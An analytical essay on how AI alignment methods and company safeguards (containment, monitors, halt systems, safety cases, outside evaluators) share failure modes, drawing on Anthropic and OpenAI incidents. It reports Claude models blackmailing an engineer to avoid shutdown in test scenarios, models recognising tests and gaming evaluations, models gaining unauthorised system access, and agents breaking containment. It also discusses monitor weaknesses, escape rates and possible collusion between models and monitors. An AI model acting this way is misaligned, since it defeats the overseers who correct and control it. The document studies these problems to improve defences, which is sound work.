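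### What a different method is worth

Dung and Mai conclude that a method's value depends on which other methods fail at the same time. Researchers should therefore often choose a method that fails under different conditions from the others over a more reliable one that fails along with them.

Suppose current methods would work in 75 of 100 possible futures. A new method that works in those 75 and one more would work 76% of the time, but it would add only one future in which at least one method works. A method that works in just ten futures would add five if five of those ten are among the 25 where current methods fail.

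The most unusual methods tend to be the most burdensome. A Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, and iterated amplification needs a person to split up every task. Companies that fear falling behind are unlikely to accept these burdens, so Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might develop such methods instead. Representation engineering is an exception, because its burden is fairly small and it shares only two failure modes with human feedback.

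They also suggest keeping some methods in reserve. For example, if models began to resist being shut down, developers would benefit from having another training method ready. A reserve method takes fewer resources than one in constant use, but someone has to develop it before it is needed, and switching to it would take time.

Some methods may also be impossible to combine. Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training and representation engineering fit the way companies now train models. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model learns its abilities and its alignment in the same process, and Scientist AI needs new training methods. A developer might therefore have to choose between two very different methods and be unable to use one as a backup for the other.

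### How reliable the ratings are

The ratings are the judgements of two researchers, who call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". Their written explanations don't match their table in several places.

| Rating | In the table | In the text |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI, capability | unclear | a failure mode |
| iterated amplification, deception and collusion | not failure modes | possible failure modes |
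| representation engineering, cost | not a failure mode | "low-cost" in one passage, "moderate" in another |
| representation engineering, generalisation | a failure mode | a key failure mode in one passage, not one in another |

The disagreement between the table and the text matters most for iterated amplification. The table lists two failure modes for it, and Dung and Mai recommend it partly because it has so few. If the text is correct, it has four, almost as many as human feedback, and the resources it requires would be harder to justify. The main conclusion about human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training doesn't depend on any of the cells in dispute.

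Counting shared failure modes can also mislead, because some are much more likely than others. Suppose there were a 20% chance that alignment training generalises dangerously and a 1% chance of each of the other conditions. Two methods that shared only dangerous generalisation would have a 20% chance of being exposed to joint failure, compared with at most 5% for two methods that shared five of the other conditions.

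Some of the failure modes also overlap. A model that behaves well in training and badly afterwards could show either deception or dangerous generalisation. Similarly, extreme capability is a problem for human feedback largely because people can no longer evaluate the work. Methods that are vulnerable to both failure modes in such a pair may therefore share only one weakness. Cost makes developers less likely to use a method, but doesn't make the method fail in use.

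Two methods marked "yes" for the same condition also don't necessarily fail together, since each has only some chance of failing in that condition. To estimate how much protection the second method adds, researchers would need to count joint failures, as they have for AI judges. That is hard for disasters that haven't happened, but they can study some of the conditions in current models.

### Whether alignment training carries over to new situations

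Dangerous generalisation affects six of the seven methods in the table, more than any other failure mode. A milder failure to generalise has already occurred in Anthropic's models. In fictional scenarios published in 2025, Claude 4 models and models from other companies sometimes misbehaved, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to a gap in the training of the Claude 4 models. Nearly all of their safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, but in the tests the models acted on their own with software tools. In this unfamiliar setting, they seem to have fallen back on what they learned from their original training text, which includes many stories about dangerous AI. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude.

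The researchers then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it chose to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 22% |
| good behaviour in scenarios like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| the same, with better explanations of the reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
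| a larger set with explanations | 85 million | about 1% |
| advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of the right action had surprisingly little effect, even though the scenarios closely resembled the tests. Adding good reasons for the action worked much better. The most efficient training used conversations in which the model advised a user who faced a dilemma, although the model did not face the dilemma itself.

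The advice also did better in a separate automated audit of a wider range of behaviour. Training on scenarios like the tests improved the test scores without a similar improvement in the audit. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

A test is a safeguard, so training a model on something very similar to the test can make the training and the test fail together. If the training corrects only the behaviour that the test measures, the model will pass the test and still misbehave elsewhere. The test would have given a better warning if the developers had kept it separate from the training.

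For example, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those used to test it, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. It was also good at recognising tests. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about research into models' internal workings, attributes its 0% misalignment score in Anthropic's evaluations to this ability.

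Researchers at Anthropic responded by steering the model's internal representations to suppress this awareness, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* cites as an example of useful work for a pre-release audit. Steering can help where a more realistic test might not, because testers don't have to invent a scenario that the model can't recognise as a test. This supports Dung and Mai's view that methods based on a model's internals fail under different conditions from other methods.

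Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories in which AI characters behaved well. Although this material did not target the tests, training on a large set of it reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, and combining the different kinds of training improved results further.

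This is encouraging evidence for varied training, but its parts have a lot in common. AI models wrote the documents, stories and advice, all of which express the same principles. To produce the advice, Claude reviewed each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. A mistake in the constitution, or in Claude's understanding of it, could therefore affect every kind of training at once.

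Earlier training can also change the effect of later training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values if they were first trained on different documents about how they should behave. A developer therefore can't assume that a fine-tuning method that worked on one model will have the same effect on another. Similarly, deleting a gene can be harmless in one strain of yeast and harmful in a very similar one.

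By the end of 2026, these methods had not solved the problem. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This does not contradict the results from May, which came from older models and a limited set of tests. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

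Incidents outside fictional scenarios support the same conclusion. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed these incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems. The alignment problems were motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

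Such problems may also be getting harder to notice by reading a model's written reasoning. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This would weaken every safeguard that depends on reading a model's reasoning, whichever company built it.

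### One strong argument or many layers

If so many methods share weaknesses, concentrating on one very good safeguard might be better. The forum post *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) makes this case for threats from an intelligent adversary, such as a hostile state or a superhuman AI. Any number of consumer firewalls and antivirus programs may fail to stop a state's hackers, and adding another would hardly slow them down. More layers also make the system harder to analyse and give an attacker more interactions to exploit.

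OscarD would therefore prefer one strong, fairly simple argument that a superhuman AI is aligned, with steps that people can easily check, over many independent but vaguer arguments. There is also a psychological concern that researchers may avoid the problem of aligning such an AI because it seems so difficult, and build lesser defences instead.

OscarD accepts the main reply, that even a very convincing argument may contain an unnoticed flaw. Suppose the risk of disaster is one in a million if an argument is right and 10% if it is wrong, and there is a 1% chance that it is wrong. The overall risk is then about one in 1,000, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw. A backup that halved the 10% risk would help far more than a refinement that lowered the one-in-a-million risk to one in a billion.

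A mathematical proof of safety would not remove this difficulty, because the definition of safety used in the proof may be too narrow. Dung and Mai add that a system with a proof of safety may perform too poorly for anyone to use, and people would then rely on a less safe one.

Littlewood and Rushby's limit on the risk is p × q, where p is the chance that all the ordinary layers fail and q is the chance that the strong argument is flawed, assuming that no shared mistake affects both. If the layers stop nine attacks in ten, they make the risk ten times smaller. But if the adversary can defeat all of them, p is practically 1, and only a better argument will help. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how well ordinary layers would work against a very capable AI, which nobody has been able to measure.

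Commenters on the post disagreed about whether weak layers count as defence in depth. Chris Leong compared them to placing six children in front of a tank. Another commenter, zeshen, replied that safety engineers add barriers because even a strong one can fail, not to justify using weak ones. OscarD answered that resources are limited, so people must still choose between a few strong layers and many weaker ones. Weak layers can be worthwhile if they fail under different conditions, delay an attack, or reveal that one has begun.

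Few arguments of the kind OscarD wants exist for large AI models. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who helped develop both human feedback and iterated amplification, describes an attempt to make such arguments possible. He had just returned to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which is looking for ways to explain exactly how a neural network produces its behaviour. Researchers could then use these explanations to predict what the network would do in new situations and train it to avoid the bad outcomes.

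Christiano wants this as a backup because he thinks current methods could fail together. Many researchers try to influence how models generalise by adjusting their training, but very capable models might learn to do whatever training rewards, regardless of the adjustments. Monitoring methods could all stop working once people can't recognise harmful behaviour even when someone points it out. Better detection would reveal the problem but might not provide a remedy. He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman.

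He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. Its plan requires that finding an explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network, and he thinks this is less likely than not. He estimates that the work might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%, which he considers a large reduction for one project.

There is a good argument for spending the effort on current methods instead, which Christiano acknowledges as one of the main arguments against a project like ARC. He thinks current methods could probably work in principle, but that developers may apply them badly. A commenter was more pessimistic, saying that recent cybersecurity incidents had occurred at roughly similar rates in all models even though companies had invested very different amounts in alignment. If that is correct, the companies' methods may be less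 different, or less effective, than they appear.

Another commenter objected that even a complete explanation of a model would not identify which of its actions people would accept, because that depends on their intentions and circumstances. Christiano asks a more definite question, such as how likely an investigation would be to find that something had gone horribly wrong. He accepts that an AI might take over in a way that an investigation would miss, and that dealing with this would need further work.

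Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed reducing the danger that safeguards have to contain. In *Minimality principle* (2017), he argues that the first artificial general intelligence should carry out the least dangerous plan that would prevent later ones from causing a catastrophe. He means the plan that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AI, even if another plan involves fewer risky-looking actions.

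An AI that searches for strategies in every field at once could find harmful ones that its operators never considered. Yudkowsky would confine most of its searches to a single field. The AI would need permission to search more widely, and the operators would check the results before it continued.

This applies economy of design to the AI's thinking, and it resembles the microkernel approach of moving as much work as possible out of privileged mode. People would have fewer dangerous events to inspect. But nobody can yet draw a reliable boundary around one kind of thought in a large neural network, as code does explicitly for a microkernel. Restricting an AI's searches would probably also make it less useful, so developers may not be willing to do it, a weakness this principle shares with Scientist AI.

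## Containment, halt systems and outside reviewers at AI companies

OpenAI does not yet trust alignment training alone to keep its newest models from doing harm. During training, it relies mainly on containment (keeping the model away from outside systems) and on monitoring what the model does. The company described this approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. Earlier that year, some of its AI agents had broken through the limits meant to contain them.

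A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists the four kinds of safeguard that OpenAI combines: alignment training, barriers around the model, classifiers that block dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring that lets staff intervene. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on the barriers and monitoring. The barriers are the first safeguard it relaxes. Once employees start using a model in their jobs, the model can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring.

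Other developers also plan to stack safeguards. The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report counted 12 companies that had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how a company intends to manage the risks of its most capable models, so the count doesn't show how many companies have working safeguards. The same edition found little evidence of how well most safeguards work in real use.

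### What each safeguard does

OpenAI adopted or strengthened five safeguards in the second half of 2026.

| Safeguard | What it does | What it shares with the others |
|---|---|---|
| training without live internet access | prevents models from reaching outside systems | computers, network and security staff |
| continual testing of the containment | detects ways out before a model uses them | models from the same developer as the contained ones |
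| Control Room, a central halt system | limits how long a misbehaving model keeps running | the monitors that raise the alarm |
| written safety cases | prevent training runs whose risks nobody can justify | evidence from the tests and monitors |
| reviews before wider use | prevent or limit the use of a dangerous model | the same evidence and the same senior managers |

Training models on a stored copy of the web, without live internet access, is closer to economy of design than to redundancy, because it removes a connection rather than adding a guard to it. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI cannot isolate the models completely, because tests need some outside links to run and to let staff monitor them. Monitoring therefore depends partly on connections that weaken the containment.

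OpenAI tested the barriers by having teams of its strongest models look for ways through them, which used hundreds of billions of tokens. The models found flaws that led OpenAI to send fixes to several open-source projects. The models found no easy way out that the monitors would miss, but Constantin reports that OpenAI expects future models to find flaws it doesn't yet know about.

Using similar models to test containment and to be contained is less of a problem than using similar models to check each other's answers. A flaw that the testers can't find is probably also hard for a similar model in training to find. The danger comes from a more capable model, or from one that makes more attempts. If testers make 10,000 independent escape attempts and none succeeds, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about three in 10,000 would succeed. At a rate of three in 10,000, a million attempts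 during training would produce about 300 escapes.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a halt system of the same name that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It covers all the company's research in which models produce output, including training and evaluation. It acts on the systems that run the models, so it works even if a researcher has not written a stop function into their program.

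It also stops models' output if Control Room itself fails. This makes unnecessary stops more likely, but a stopped training run mainly wastes time and money. An airliner's flight-control computers could not use the same rule.

The 35 seconds do not include the time taken to notice a problem and decide what to do. During a September incident, OpenAI's monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before staff stopped it. A halt system shortens only the last part of this delay. OpenAI now stops a job automatically if its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, which removes the wait for a decision in that case.

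Agents can also do a lot in the 35 seconds before the halt takes effect. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on one mathematical problem. If each wrote 100 tokens a second, they would write 35 million tokens in that time, and halting them would not undo anything they had already done.

The halt system therefore depends on the monitors, because a model they miss can keep running no matter how fast the halt system is. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found several new weaknesses in the monitors during a trial test.

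Safety cases and reviews are meant to catch problems before a model trains further or reaches more people. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Full safety cases are still an aim, and OpenAI acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI judges its own safety cases, whereas an outside inspectorate judged Sizewell B's.

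A model has to pass a safety review before OpenAI moves it from research to internal use, and another before public release. The company's internal safety advisory group may check these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The reviewers are different people from those who run the monitors, but they see much of the same evidence. If the monitors have missed a model's bad behaviour, the safety case will probably omit it and the reviewers may approve the model.

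### The weaknesses they share

The five safeguards use different mechanisms, but one company pays for them all. Monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, and the new safeguards have delayed research. If a competitor pulled ahead, managers might weaken several safeguards at once by cutting the monitoring budget, shortening the tests and hurrying the reviews. James Reason classed such decisions as latent conditions.

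This is possible, but OpenAI is not known to have done it so far. In 2026 the company twice did the opposite, pausing some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer and the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Both pauses followed serious incidents, so they don't show how the company would act after a long quiet period.

The models are another shared dependency. OpenAI expects them to do most of its security work, so if they share a blind spot, the barriers they help build, the tests they run and the alerts they review could all miss the same flaw. The company has tried to separate some parts. After the September incident, it added blocks at two layers that it describes as independent of each other, but only attempts to defeat both would show how independent they are.

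### Reviewers from outside the company

Outside reviewers can add a different kind of check because they don't answer to the company's managers. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give such reviewers access similar to its employees', and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same.

Anthropic's arrangement is the broader of the two. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that six METR employees have company equipment, office space and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) states that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require the removal of certain sensitive information.

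The effect of that rule was clear in November, when METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, had spent 11 weeks at the company and held about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers could not check it. METR still had more freedom than in its earlier review of several companies, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which it could disclose only the non-public information that the companies approved.

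Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that reviewers should not hold shares in the company they review or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for the November report, but it relied partly on Anthropic's own AI models to assess the company. Anthropic provided the models for free, and METR used them mostly for data analysis.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't take away, and too little independence. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. These objections apply most strongly to treating METR as a regulator. A reviewer without authority can still find a problem and publish it, as METR did when it estimated that Anthropic was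 improving its models about twice as fast as before.

OpenAI announced agreements with four reviewers, which it calls embedded assessors, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a limited task.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | six people for four months |
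| METR | misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a separate test of the monitors planned | sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | how well OpenAI's internal tests measure alignment | six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | models' internal activations during training | reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the publication rules that Apollo agreed to. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain its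 own limits "meta-transparency". The right is a useful safeguard against false reassurance because readers can at least learn that something is missing.

Critics say the access falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told MPR News (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. By early December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's work, possibly too much for it to reach a definite answer, according to EconoTimes'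 *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*.

The four assessors are also less varied than they may seem, because all of them depend on what OpenAI shows them. METR reviews both OpenAI and Anthropic, so if its methods can't detect a certain kind of misbehaviour, it will probably miss it at both companies.

### Audits required by law

SB 315, an Illinois law signed in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to do so. The main difference from the arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic is that the law requires the audits, so a company can't end them when they become inconvenient.

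However, annual audits are slow. OpenAI's July and September incidents were less than three months apart, so a yearly audit could easily have come after both. Embedded reviewers can examine a training run in progress, while there is still time to change it.

Auditors also need claims they can check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. An auditor could confirm that a company had run every test in its safety framework without knowing whether the tests were any good. The same concern applies to embedded reviewers, though they have more opportunity to try new methods. Apollo has partly addressed the problem by testing specific claims, such as the claim that training did not reward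 models for undermining their developers.

### How extra safeguards can backfire

Scott Sagan applied reasoning like Charles Perrow's to organisations. His 2004 paper on guarding nuclear facilities, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, describes three ways that extra protection can make a system less safe.

Sagan's first concern was that safeguards can fail from a common cause, and that a guard can be that cause. Suppose each guard has an independent one in 1,000 chance of helping thieves. A site with ten guards has about a 1% chance of employing at least one who would, and a site with 50 has almost a 5% chance. Adding guards may stop more outsiders, but it also adds people who could help thieves from inside.

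Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which is good evidence that AI safeguards share weaknesses. Different layers can also fail in the same incident, as security and alignment both did when Claude models gained unauthorised access to computer systems. This does not prove a common cause, because containment is only tested when a model tries to do something it shouldn't. The AI equivalent of a corrupt guard would be a monitor that helped the model it was watching, or a tester that found a way out and didn't report it. Both remain conjecture, but they are one reason to study whether models would cooperate against their developers.

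He also warned that people may do less when they think someone else is responsible. A researcher might ignore a strange result because the monitoring team should catch it, while that team assumes the researcher would have reported it. OpenAI's four assessors could leave similar gaps, because none of their announced tasks centres on the halt system or the network barriers, and each assessor might reasonably assume that someone else is checking them.

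The evidence for this effect at AI companies is weak. It may explain why OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the September job, but staff may instead have needed the time to understand the problem or find a way to stop it. Automatic halts reduce the risk because they don't depend on a person deciding to act. Making one named person responsible for answering each alert would also help.

Sagan's remaining concern was that people take greater risks once a system seems safe. The closest example at an AI company comes from OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which says the models involved in the July incident were "operating with reduced safeguards" so that the company could fully test their abilities. OpenAI had weakened one layer where it expected another to hold. This may not have been complacency, because testers can't learn how dangerous a model could be if it refuses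 to attempt an attack. But it had the effect Sagan described, since the test was safe only if the containment worked.

Defenders of layered safeguards can reply that a company would have to take much more risk to cancel a real improvement. If a new barrier reduces the chance of an escape from one in 100 training runs to one in 1,000, the company would have to do ten times as many equally risky runs to lose the whole benefit. This is less reassuring if each run also involves a much more capable model, because the one in 1,000 estimate may no longer hold. OpenAI resumed training after adding safeguards, but it has not published such estimates, so outsiders can't tell whether it now accepts more risk per run than before.

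Outside reviewers might also encourage risk-taking by reassuring the public and lawmakers, but METR's November report seems to have had the opposite effect so far. According to MPR News, the report raised concern about how close companies were to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and some people in the field called for new regulation.
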